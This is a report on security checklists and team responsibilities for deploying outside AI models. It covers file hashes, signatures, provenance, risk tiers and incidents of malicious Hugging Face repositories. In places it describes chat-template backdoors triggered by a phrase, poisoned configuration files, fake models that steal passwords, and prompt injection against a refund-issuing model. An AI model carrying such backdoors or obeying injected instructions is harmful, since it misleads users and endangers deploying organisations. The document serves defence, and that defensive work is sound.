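# Security checklists for product, developer and security teams before deploying externally sourced AI models

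## What a team takes in when it adopts an outside model

An externally sourced AI model is one that the organisation deploying it did not train. Many organisations build products on such models because reusing a trained model costs far less than training one. Hugging Face is the best-known model hub, a site where people publish and download models. It hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

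A security checklist for an outside model lists questions that someone must answer, with evidence, before the model reaches users. Some concern ordinary software security, since a model comes with code, packages and a supplier like any other component. The rest are specific to AI, because a model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read the way a reviewer reads source code.

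### Three routes, and the checks each one allows

A team that downloads a model holds its files, and most checks require them. Models available for download are called open-weight, where the weights are the numbers the model learned in training. The files often come from someone other than the company that trained the model. Companies usually publish the weights at full precision, and volunteers then produce quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, the most common format for quantised copies, in about 180,000 repositories. A team that downloads one of these copies has two parties to ask about, the company that trained the model and whoever made the copy.

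With a hosted model, the vendor keeps the weights on its own machines and the customer sends requests over a network. The customer has no file to hash or scan, but it can record the exact model name, read the vendor's terms and test the model's outputs.

A customer who suspects that a provider sometimes answers with a cheaper model can test the returned text. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that does this with 200 requests. The auditor runs a local copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each response is under it. The auditor then corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch, such as those caused by an undocumented sampling setting, and counts the responses that still look wrong. On 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In simulated mixtures where a substitute answered one request in ten, the audit detected the substitution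 at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never detected it in one of the others. Because the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, the method works for open-weight models hosted by someone else but not for closed models.

A model can also arrive inside other software, such as a helpdesk package, and the buyer may not know which model it is. In that case, the buyer mostly checks documents. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, from New Zealand's NCSC and the cyber agencies of seven other countries, advises organisations to require a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. It also suggests contract terms that grant audit rights and restrict the supplier's use of customer data for training. These documents are weaker evidence about the model than about the supplier, because the buyer still has not examined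 the model.

| Check | Downloaded weights | Hosted model | Model inside other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, signature and scan of the files | Yes | No | Only if the supplier installs the files on the team's machines |
| Trial in a sandbox (an isolated environment without credentials or sensitive data) | Yes | No, though the team can isolate its own application | Sometimes, for the whole product |
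| Fixing the version | Yes, and the team can keep its own copy | Only if the vendor offers fixed model names | Only by holding back product updates |
| Tests of behaviour | Yes | Yes, from outputs | Yes, through the product's own interface |
| Contract terms and audit rights | Rarely more than a licence | Yes, as far as the vendor agrees | Yes, as far as the supplier agrees |

### What arrives with a downloaded model

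A model running in production has at least seven parts. The outermost is the container, a packaged operating environment that holds the system files and the server program that takes requests. Inside it, a loading library such as Hugging Face's Transformers reads the model's files. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library first reads the configuration, which gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar details, and builds a model of that shape filled with random numbers. It then replaces the random numbers with the weights.

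Some models have a design that the library does not support, so their publishers add custom Python files that define how the model applies its weights. If a developer enables the option to trust this code, the library runs it on the developer's machine with the same privileges as any other local program. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories containing such code across five hubs.

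Once the model is in memory, every request also passes through a chat template and a tokeniser. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text in numerical form. The chat template, a small program, turns a conversation into one long text with markers that show who spoke, and the tokeniser cuts that text into tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, two chat models built on the same base model can need different markers, and the wrong ones make a model perform drastically worse.

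An attacker can do harm through any of these parts and leave the weights alone:

- The configuration can redirect the loader. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes a key in Hugging Face configuration files that an attacker can edit so that it points to a malicious model in another repository.
- A changed tokeniser can alter how dangerous strings break into pieces, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out. The survey adds that an adapter, a small file of extra weights that some teams load on top of a model, can change its behaviour while the base weights stay the same.
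- The loading library can itself be faulty. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes one in Transformers versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1: the library fetched Python files from a remote source and wrote them to disk before it asked the user for consent.

So a team that has checked the weights has checked one part of seven.

### What a hash, a signature and a provenance record prove

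A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. When the team's hash matches the publisher's, the team has the file that the publisher hashed, which rules out a damaged or swapped download. The check does not detect changes made before publication, as New Zealand's NCSC notes. A match is also weak evidence when the hash and the file come from the same compromised page, since the attacker could have replaced both.

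A signature ties the file to a key holder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format in which the publisher lists every file in the bundle with its hash and signs the whole list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the expected publisher signed the list and that the files have not changed since. The verifier has to know in advance whose signature to look for, because a stranger can produce a valid signature over a malicious file.

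It also matters which files the signature covers. The list can include the weights, configuration and tokeniser, but a publisher may sign fewer files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an adversary who changes only wrappers, configuration files and metadata. A signature over the weights alone would still verify after such an attack. A signature also helps only if someone checks it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement at download is still manual.

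Provenance is the record of where a model came from, what it was built from and who changed it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* treats provenance as a step beyond signing alone. At the coalition's first level, a signature protects the model as a single object. At the second, linked signatures trace the model back to the models and components used to build it. At the third, the publisher adds structured attestations, which are signed statements in a fixed format. A provenance record contains its signers' claims, but someone has to repeat the work to confirm them.

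Almost nobody can rebuild a quantised model exactly from its source using only the published information. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained a usable weight file. None of the 198 came with enough published information for an outsider to rebuild the quantised file byte for byte. This is partly because the test required a record of the build environment, and GGUF has no field for one. The obstacle is missing information more than any technical limit. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two unrecorded settings and rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

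Even a perfect rebuild would show only that the copy matches its source. A publisher can train a backdoor (behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears) into a model, hash the files correctly, sign them with its real key and describe their history truthfully. The harmful model will then pass all these checks.

### Four kinds of failure

Loading a model can run code that came with it. Some serialisation formats, the ways of writing a model to a file, can carry instructions that run when the file is opened, and custom code runs by design. If the code is malicious, the attacker can reach whatever the loading program can, including passwords and internal systems. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites monitoring that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months. It also cites scans of 1.41 million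 repositories by the security firm Protect AI, which had flagged 51,700 models as "unsafe or suspicious" by April 2025, though that is not a count of attacks. When a vendor hosts the model, the vendor is the first to bear this risk.

**Hidden or altered behaviour.** A model may load without errors but behave in ways its users would not accept. It may perform worse in general, show a bias on chosen subjects, or carry a backdoor. Fogel and colleagues built backdoors by adding fewer than ten lines to a chat template, without changing the weights. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase appeared, with no measurable loss on ordinary requests. A team that tests such a model only on ordinary requests will therefore miss the backdoor, so testing for backdoors requires separate methods.

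**The model may not be the one advertised.** On a hub, an attacker can copy a good model, add a payload and publish the result as an improved version. A hosted endpoint may run a different model from the one it names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprinting can at best show which model is probably running, and Zhang and colleagues do not generalise their findings to the 14 resellers they did not audit in this way.

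Teams can easily avoid resellers who hide their sources, but a model sold under its own name may also differ from the original. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier test that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, because their output differed from the reference. Quantisation could explain some of these differences without any intent to deceive. Either way, published results for the original model may not describe what the customer's users receive.

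A model can change after a team has approved it. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks a trusted publisher's account and replaces files in a popular repository. A team that loads "the latest version" would pick up the replacement at its next download. Teams can defend against this by pinning the model, which means fixing it to one exact version. For models with custom code, Hugging Face recommends pinning to a specific commit by its identifier.

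Hosted models change too, usually for innocent reasons. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four updates between late June and late November to "chat-latest", a name that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI recommends other models for production. Fixed names help only partly. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind each model name constant, but warns that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault in two models without changing their names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A team's approval of a hosted model therefore needs to include a retest date, even if the model name in its code never changes.

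### Three teams and the checklist item

No single team has enough information to catch all of this. The product team decides whether the product needs the model and what the model may be used for. It knows the users, the licence and the contract, but seldom opens a model file. Developers choose the exact version and how it loads, and they can see the files, packages and application code. The security team decides what the running model may access and which findings block a release. It sees scan results, network traffic and incidents elsewhere in the organisation. In a small company, one person may do all three jobs, but the decisions remain separate.

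New Zealand's NCSC attaches a "key question" to most of the risks it lists, for example "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" That question is a good way to open a conversation with a supplier, but it is too loose for a checklist because "we are careful" would answer it. In this report, a checklist item is a question with an owner, required evidence and a stop condition, meaning the result that keeps the model out of the release. The table turns the NCSC's question into a checklist item for a downloaded model and a counterpart for a hosted one.

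| Question | Owner | Required evidence | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the model files in this release match the version we approved? | Developer team | Commit identifier, list of files with their hashes, and the signer's identity if the publisher signs | Any file is missing from the list or has a different hash |
| Does the application call the exact model name we tested? | Developer team | The name in the production settings, with the date and results of the last test | The name is a moving pointer, or the retest date has passed |

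Teams need a lasting record of the evidence for their checklist answers. New Zealand's NCSC recommends a registry of the specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. A checklist item with no evidence in the registry counts as unanswered, even if its owner is sure of the answer.

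## Who is responsible for which check

Each checklist item needs to name the person who runs the check, the person who accepts the result, and the person who is accountable if nobody runs it. One person can sometimes hold more than one of these roles, but listing only "developer team" as the owner doesn't identify who holds any of them.

### Doing, approving and answering for a check

The doer runs the check and saves the evidence. The approver reads the evidence and decides whether the item passes. The accountable owner makes sure the check happens, that it happens again when the model changes, and that someone fills in when the doer is away. Owners can delegate the work, but they remain accountable for it.

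Organisations often record this division of work in a RACI chart, which names who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance for cloud services, uses one in *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2024). A RACI chart has no separate column for approval, so the accountable person often approves the work. This is a poor fit for model checks because the person under pressure to finish a check also decides whether it passed.

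An item can have several doers but only one accountable owner. With two owners, each can reasonably wait for the other.

The person who does a check must be able to open the relevant file, setting or contract and tell a good result from a bad one. The accountable owner should be whoever would have to withdraw the product or clean up the incident, since they have a lasting reason to keep the evidence current. The approver should have no stake in the launch date.

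If a model exists only as a pickle file, a format that can run code when a program opens it, a developer documents why no safer version will do, because the developer knows the format and has the file. The lead developer is accountable for the exception, because the file could infect their systems first. A security engineer decides whether to allow it, because they lose nothing if the launch is a week late.

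The person who knows a model best is often the one who proposed it and wants to ship it. That person can still do the check if someone else approves the result. Security staff are biased too, and may refuse borderline cases because they take the blame for breaches and get little credit for launches. Teams can limit both biases by writing down a stop condition before anyone sees the result.

### What official guidance says about roles

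The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the joint guidance that New Zealand's NCSC and seven other agencies now share. The March 2026 revision added advice on updating risk management, quarantining outside data and testing models' performance, according to the Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The agencies divide the AI supply chain into six components (training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services) and pose ten key questions across them.

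The agencies address these questions to a supplier or a whole organisation, so a team that wants to use them has to sort them by who could answer:

- Three questions concern the quality, poisoning and exposure of training data, and one asks how the designers made the model resilient to unusual inputs. Only whoever trained the model can answer these fully. Procurement staff can put them to a vendor, and a data scientist can look for answers in a downloaded model's documentation.
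- Three questions concern compromised model files, malicious changes to the model and hidden malware. Developers and security staff can gather at least some of this evidence themselves.
- The question on software dependencies belongs with developers, and the one on infrastructure with whoever runs the machines.
- The last question asks how the organisation avoids risk from a third party's poor security habits. Procurement and security staff need to answer it together.

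The agencies also warn that working with third parties can blur who is responsible for what and leave gaps. They advise customers to write a shared responsibility model into the contract, dividing security tasks between supplier and customer. Suppliers should also report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, includes a survey in which 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered, all in connection with a workshop on the subject, so the survey doesn't show how common the problem is.

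A contract defines each company's duties. For work inside the organisation, the agencies recommend clear communication channels and staff training, but they do not assign checks to specific teams.

**The UK code and the ETSI standard.** Named roles appear in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code that the government took to ETSI, a European standards body. The resulting standard is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its current version, 2.1.1, dates from December 2025, and ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Both documents define five groups:

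- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
- System Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure. ETSI's definition also covers ongoing maintenance.
- Data Custodians control permissions for the data, protect its integrity and set policies for its use.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected entities are people and technologies that the system touches only indirectly.

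In these documents, "Developer" usually means an organisation and never a job title. ETSI requires Developers to document where public training data came from and to release hashes of the model components they share. If a product manager assigned these duties to in-house developers, the developers would need information that only the original publisher has.

An organisation's role depends on what it does with the model. According to the UK government, an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is likely to be a System Operator, while a software vendor that offers AI services to customers is likely to be a Developer. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model also fits the definition of a Developer because it has adapted the model. One organisation can hold both roles.

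System Operators must carry out due diligence on external components, re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and test the system before deployment. If they choose a poorly documented model, they must justify the choice in writing and add controls to reduce the risk. ETSI recommends independent security testers but does not require them.

Under the standard, product, developer and security staff all share the single role of System Operator, and the organisation has to divide the work among them. Developers should support the operator's tests, but a team that downloads a quantised copy of a model from a volunteer may have no contract and nobody to ask, and would then have to do all the testing itself.

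The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) divides an AI system into layers for business use, information, application, platform and model provider. It also describes eight kinds of participant, such as application developers and model providers, and shows how a customer's duties grow as it takes over more of the system. The three routes by which a model reaches a team correspond roughly to three of the framework's operating models.

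| How the model arrives | Closest operating model in CoSAI's framework | What the customer must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on rented machines | Infrastructure as a service | The model's procurement, licence, deployment and safety, plus the software that serves and monitors it |
| Hosted model in the team's own application | AI platform as a service | Choice of vendor, evaluation of the model, and the application's design and safety systems |
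| Model inside other software | AI software as a service | Configuration, usage policy and data governance, with no duties at the model layer |

CoSAI's central principle is that every activity should have exactly one accountable party, but its framework does not always follow this. Its summary of evidence lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers, and for highly autonomous agents, the agent provider and the application developer share accountability. A whole layer is probably too large for one owner. The rule is easier to follow for a single checklist item, such as comparing a file's hash with the published one.

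Some of the framework also applies to internal teams. One of its sample prompts, for an AI assistant that drafts responsibility plans, distinguishes who implements a control, who verifies it and who may accept the remaining risk. CoSAI also offers a template for a governance committee, with an executive sponsor and leads for compliance or legal, operations or security, applications or development, platform or infrastructure, and vendor management. The template has no product lead, although product staff know best who will use the model and for what.

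CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and internal policy. Within an organisation, the simplest consequence is to exclude a model from the release if a checklist item lacks evidence.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) also assigns roles to organisations: model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider, cloud service provider and AI customer. Version 1.1 adds a Model Security domain with 13 controls on model integrity, protection of the weights and security of the running model, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). A company that builds a product on a hosted model is an application provider to its users and a customer of the model's vendor, so it may need the guidelines for both roles.

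The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell organisations to document security duties across IT, security, legal, compliance, operations, HR, engineering and business units. For platform companies, the alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) require annual assessors to be independent of the teams that develop and operate the system, and require a designated person or team to fix each audit finding.

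### Oxford's checklist, divided among three teams

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* lists 15 checks in order of stage, followed by three approval questions. Oxford requires a named owner for each model but does not divide the checks among product, developer and security staff. The table shows one way to divide them. It splits Oxford's behaviour test into two rows and puts the sandbox before both, because Oxford wants the first test to run in it.

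| Check | Accountable owner | Doer | Approver | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before download** | | | | |
| Credible publisher | Product manager | Product team member | Security engineer | Proof that the hub account and official website belong together, with notes on earlier models |
| Clear origin | Product manager | Data scientist | Security engineer | Base model, its publisher, and what the publisher discloses about training data |
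| Exact version | Lead developer | Developer | Second developer | Commit identifier in the inventory and the deployment settings |
| Low-risk file format | Lead developer | Developer | Second developer, or security engineer for an exception | Format of every file and the reason for any exception |
| Licence permits the use | Product manager | Product team member | Legal counsel | Saved licence text and a written answer about the intended use |
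| **Before testing** | | | | |
| Files match the source | Lead developer | Developer, using a script | Second developer | Published hashes beside the computed ones |
| Scan before loading | Security lead | Developer, using a script | Security engineer | Scanner versions, full output and hashes of the scanned files |
| Warnings and repository changes | Security lead | Developer | Security engineer | Dated notes on hub warnings, open security issues and recent changes to the weights |
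| Reputation beyond popularity | Product manager | Product team member | Security engineer | Organisations known to use the model, citations and issue history |
| Known incidents | Security lead | Security engineer | Second security engineer | Databases searched, search terms, date and findings |
| **Before deployment** | | | | |
| First run in a sandbox | Security lead | Developer | Security engineer | Network rules, list of credentials present, and source of the test data |
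| Tests for false, biased or unsafe output | Product manager | Data scientist | Reviewer outside the project | Prompts, results, and a pass mark set in advance |
| Tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leaks | Security lead | Security tester | Reviewer outside the project | Attack prompts and results |
| Minimum access | Security lead | Developer | Security engineer | List of permissions and a failed attempt to reach a blocked system |
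| Packages, containers and example code | Lead developer | Developer | Security engineer | Scan reports and a list of pinned versions |
| **Ongoing** | | | | |
| Ownership, monitoring and rollback | Product manager | Product team member | Security engineer | Inventory entry, alert recipients, review date and rollback plan |
| **Approval questions** | | | | |
| Can the team trace the model's origin and training? | Product manager | Data scientist | Security lead | Evidence from the publisher and origin checks; a "no" stops the process |
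| Did it behave acceptably in realistic and adversarial tests? | Product manager | Data scientist | Reviewer outside the project | Saved results of both sets of tests; a "no" returns the model to testing |
| Are an owner, version and review date on record? | Product manager | Product team member | Security lead | Inventory entry; a "no" returns the team to the ongoing check |

Developers do eight of the sixteen checks but are accountable for only four. Security staff approve ten, which could make them a bottleneck. They can save some time by reviewing the publisher, origin and reputation checks together, since these use much of the same evidence.

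Oxford's first approval question is whether the team can trace what the model was trained on, and a "no" means that the team should not proceed. Yet many publishers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data, and Oxford's check on origin treats non-disclosure as a risk to consider. Teams are likely to argue over whether the question rules out all these models or whether a general description of the data is enough. The product manager and security lead should agree on one reading before anyone has a favourite model, and write it into the stop condition.

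### Checks that two teams could claim

The table splits scanning between developers, who hold the files, and security staff, who can interpret the findings. A developer's download script starts the scan, because an impatient developer might load the model before security staff could start a scan by hand. A security engineer reads the output, because developers might trust a loader's safety setting too much and dismiss a warning.

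The product manager owns the publisher check, and a security engineer approves it. The product manager chose the model and can choose another, but the security engineer is more likely to recognise a fake account.

Behaviour testing seems to need two owners. Product staff can judge whether the model's answers are accurate and fair enough for the product's users, while security staff can judge whether an attacker could make the model leak data. Splitting the item in two gives each check one owner, but someone must still read both sets of results, because a filter that stops attacks may also block ordinary requests. In the table, the reviewer outside the project reads both.

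Disputes over access arise because broad permissions make an application easier to build, but security staff cannot easily tell which ones it needs. The developer can list each permission beside the feature that requires it, and the security engineer can then refuse any permission that no feature requires.

University of Oxford staff must also watch for new vulnerabilities in packages after deployment. Security teams often receive these alerts, but developers have to install the fix, so the lead developer is responsible for this check. The security engineer who forwards an alert includes a deadline for the fix.

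### Data science, legal and procurement staff

Data scientists mostly carry out checks. They can read a model's documentation critically, build a test set, and tell whether a drop in a score is more than noise. They should not approve a model that they recommended.

Lawyers approve the licence check, but they need an exact description of the use. Oxford's checklist has separate questions about commercial use, fine-tuning and hosted inference (running the model as a service for others). A lawyer can answer these from "We will fine-tune it on customer emails and sell access to it", but not from "We want to use this model". Legal staff also work with whoever fills ETSI's Data Custodian role, since that person decides which data the model may receive.

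Procurement staff matter most when a vendor hosts the model or supplies it inside other software, because the contract then replaces most of the file checks. CoSAI says customers should ask a model provider for model cards, training data documentation, bias evaluations, adversarial testing results and a bill of materials. Procurement staff can collect these documents, but a data scientist or security tester has to judge them.

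Customers should request the provider's evidence before signing, while the provider still wants the sale. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that reviewing this evidence before signing could be the most important step in reducing risk. It advises customers to examine how the provider checks its own suppliers and then sample the evidence, rather than assess every supplier further down the chain. After signing, legal, security, procurement and technical staff should review the agreement together at least once a year.

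Auditors may later ask procurement for proof that its policies and contracts include audit requirements for vendors, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells them to confirm this.

### When each team assumes another did the check

Dividing the work between teams creates a risk that one team checks a different version of the model from the one another team uses. Suppose the security team scans a model's files on Monday and the publisher uploads a new version on Tuesday. A developer who downloads the model on Wednesday gets files that nobody scanned, yet both teams report in good faith that they did their part.

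A named hand-off closes this gap by specifying what one person passes to another and what the recipient does if it doesn't arrive. In the example, the developer sends the security engineer a list of files and their hashes, and the engineer copies the hashes into the scan report. The loading script then refuses any file whose hash is missing from the report, so it rejects Wednesday's download.

Most projects need only a few hand-offs:

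- Before any download, the product manager gives the developer the approved use, the model's name and its publisher.
- Before the first load, the developer gives the security engineer the files and their hashes.
- The security engineer returns the scan result, with the same hashes, and details of the sandbox.
- The data scientist and security tester give the outside reviewer their prompts and results, including failures.
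- After deployment, the developer gives the product manager the running version and the rollback plan for the inventory.

A recipient who hears nothing should treat the check as not done. Release gates can enforce this automatically for some items.

Even when one person does a check and another approves it, an approver who trusts the first person may tick the box without opening the evidence, and the approval then adds only delay. Organisations can make this harder by asking approvers to record a detail found only in the evidence, such as the most serious failure in a set of tests.

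### Organisations without three teams

A company of five people cannot fill every role in the table, and it does not need to. One developer could do most of the checks, and a founder could be accountable for all of them. A script can compare hashes or confirm that a version number is exact, so a second person would add little to either check.

A second person matters where the decision takes judgement and the doer would benefit from a pass. Four decisions in the table fit that description:

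- whether to allow an unsafe file format or load a file despite a scanner's warning
- whether the results of the behaviour tests are good enough
- what the model may access in production
- whether to answer "yes" to the three approval questions

The second person could be an engineer from another project, a technically trained adviser or an outside tester hired for a day. Larger organisations with a distant security department face a similar shortage. *G.2.3 Roles and responsibilities* in P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply chain risk, recommends a network of security advocates across the organisation. An advocate on another development team could approve routine items and pass difficult ones to the security department.

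In a very small company, everyone may want the launch, including the founder who would approve it. The company can write its stop conditions before testing begins and pay an outsider to review the behaviour tests. If it cannot afford a reviewer, it can restrict the model to uses where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

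## Product team checks on need, source, licence and risk

The product team goes first because its answers determine how much work the other teams must do. When the team describes the intended use precisely, it sometimes finds that no new model is needed. Otherwise, it uses the description to give developers and security staff a risk tier, which sets how many checks the model needs.

### Five questions about the use

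Suppose an online retailer wants a model to help with emails about returned goods. The product manager first writes down who will use the model, what it will receive and produce, and what will happen to the output. "Returns staff receive a draft reply to each customer email, then edit and send it" is specific enough for a lawyer to compare with the licence and for a tester to test, while "AI for customer service" is not. A specific description also makes a later change of use easier to notice, such as sending the drafts unedited, which someone will probably ask for before long.

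The product team next checks whether a model the organisation has already approved would do. Each additional model brings another publisher to vet, more files to check and another licence to follow. A developer can run the approved model on fifty real emails and record where it falls short. If its replies are acceptable, a newer model's higher score on a public benchmark is a poor reason to switch. Earlier scans and hashes remain valid for the same files, but a new use needs its own tier, licence check and behaviour tests.

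The product manager then lists all the data the model will receive, including anything the application adds without the user seeing it, such as a customer's order history. If a vendor hosts the model, the vendor receives all of it too.

What the model can change matters at least as much. A model that issues refunds spends the company's money, whereas a draft has no effect until a person sends it. Anyone who can email the refund model can try to control it by putting instructions in the message, which is called prompt injection. The danger is greatest when a model reads messages from strangers, can see private data and can send data out, because a stranger can then ask it for another customer's details.

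Last, the product manager describes the worst plausible failure, who would notice it, and whether the company could undo it. The retailer can correct a mistaken refund but may not be able to correct a reply that tells a parent to keep using a recalled car seat. The model may also stop working, and staff can go back to writing replies by hand only if the company still employs enough of them.

### Setting the risk tier

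The most serious answer to any one question sets the risk tier. Averaging the answers would hide some dangers, such as those of a model that controls a factory valve but handles no personal data.

| Tier | Data | What the model can change | Worst plausible failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Public or harmless internal text | Nothing, since a person reads the output first | Wasted time, or errors that staff can easily correct | Sorting published product reviews by topic |
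| Medium | Personal or confidential data | Nothing until a person approves its draft | Harm to a customer that the company can reverse | Drafting replies to returns emails |
| High | Highly sensitive data, or private data together with strangers' messages and a way to send data out | Money, accounts or equipment, without a person's approval | Injury, heavy loss, or an unfair decision about someone's job or credit | Answering returns emails and issuing refunds automatically |

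These boundaries are a matter of judgement, and a hospital would draw them differently from a retailer. An organisation should set them before anyone proposes a particular model. The tier depends on how the model is used, so the retailer's drafting tool moves from medium to high when it starts sending replies itself.

A low risk tier can justify fewer behaviour tests and fewer signatures, but not skipping checks on the publisher and the files, because a malicious model can do damage as soon as someone loads it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake model whose loading script installed a program that stole browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. A developer would have lost the same passwords whether they wanted the model for a harmless experiment or a payment system.

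### Judging the publisher

That fake imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI released in April 2026 to find personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the genuine model was at openai/privacy-filter and the fake at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. According to HiddenLayer, the instructions differed only in telling users to run a script from the repository.

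Anyone can link from a hub page to a company's website, so such a link does not prove that the company runs the page. The product manager should start at the company's own website and follow its link to the hub. For example, the genuine Qwen account on Hugging Face, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba's model team, is labelled "company" and links to qwen.ai. An impostor could copy both details but could not easily place a link on qwen.ai. A hub's "verified" mark is useful further evidence of who controls an account, but it is not evidence about any particular file, and attackers can hijack genuine accounts.

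Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker can re-register an abandoned account name and recreate the old model's address. Software that fetches the model by name alone will then fetch the attacker's version, even though the name is correct. A product manager who relies on an old recommendation should confirm that the account has not changed hands since.

The product team next checks the account's age, its earlier releases and how it responded to reported problems. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case found by the security firm JFrog. On 24 November, a new account published a fake version of a Llama model, and five hours later the same account published another malicious model under a new name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.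 A rule against brand-new accounts would have stopped both models, but it would also delay some honest newcomers.

Patient attackers can get round such a rule. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign that hid a remote-control program at the end of GGUF files. The attacker armed it later by changing the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. That makes such files rare, though a scan counts only the attacks it can detect. A repository can become malicious after a product manager has checked it, so the developer also has to confirm the exact repository and version.

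A modified model has two publishers to vet, and some changes remove protections the team may be counting on. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean someone has removed the safeguards. A retailer that chose one for its speed could end up with a customer-service model that refuses almost no requests. The tags help only if the uploader is honest, so the evidence should include a description of what changed and why.

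### Why download counts are weak evidence

In October 2026 the firm Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, which an attacker had published through seven accounts (summarised in Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The attacker presented them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. Allowing a repository's custom code to run started the attacker's program before any model loaded.

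The most popular fake, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

Pluto Security warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one machine that fetches a model every time it restarts can add many downloads, as can a script that inflates the count. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which would be low for 28,000 hijacked servers. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many victims there were, and it is not evidence that the model is genuine.

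Likes and rankings are also unreliable. The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Someone choosing a model from that list would have seen it before the original. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed patterns typical of automatic generation.

A low download count proves little too, since every genuine release starts at zero. The repository's contents are more informative. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a separate fake from March that had 108 downloads in three days. Its only payload was a 10.2-kilobyte file, far too small for a working language model, which is normally hundreds of megabytes or more. A product manager with no security training could have noticed the file's size on the hub's file page.

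### What CISA asks beyond an open licence

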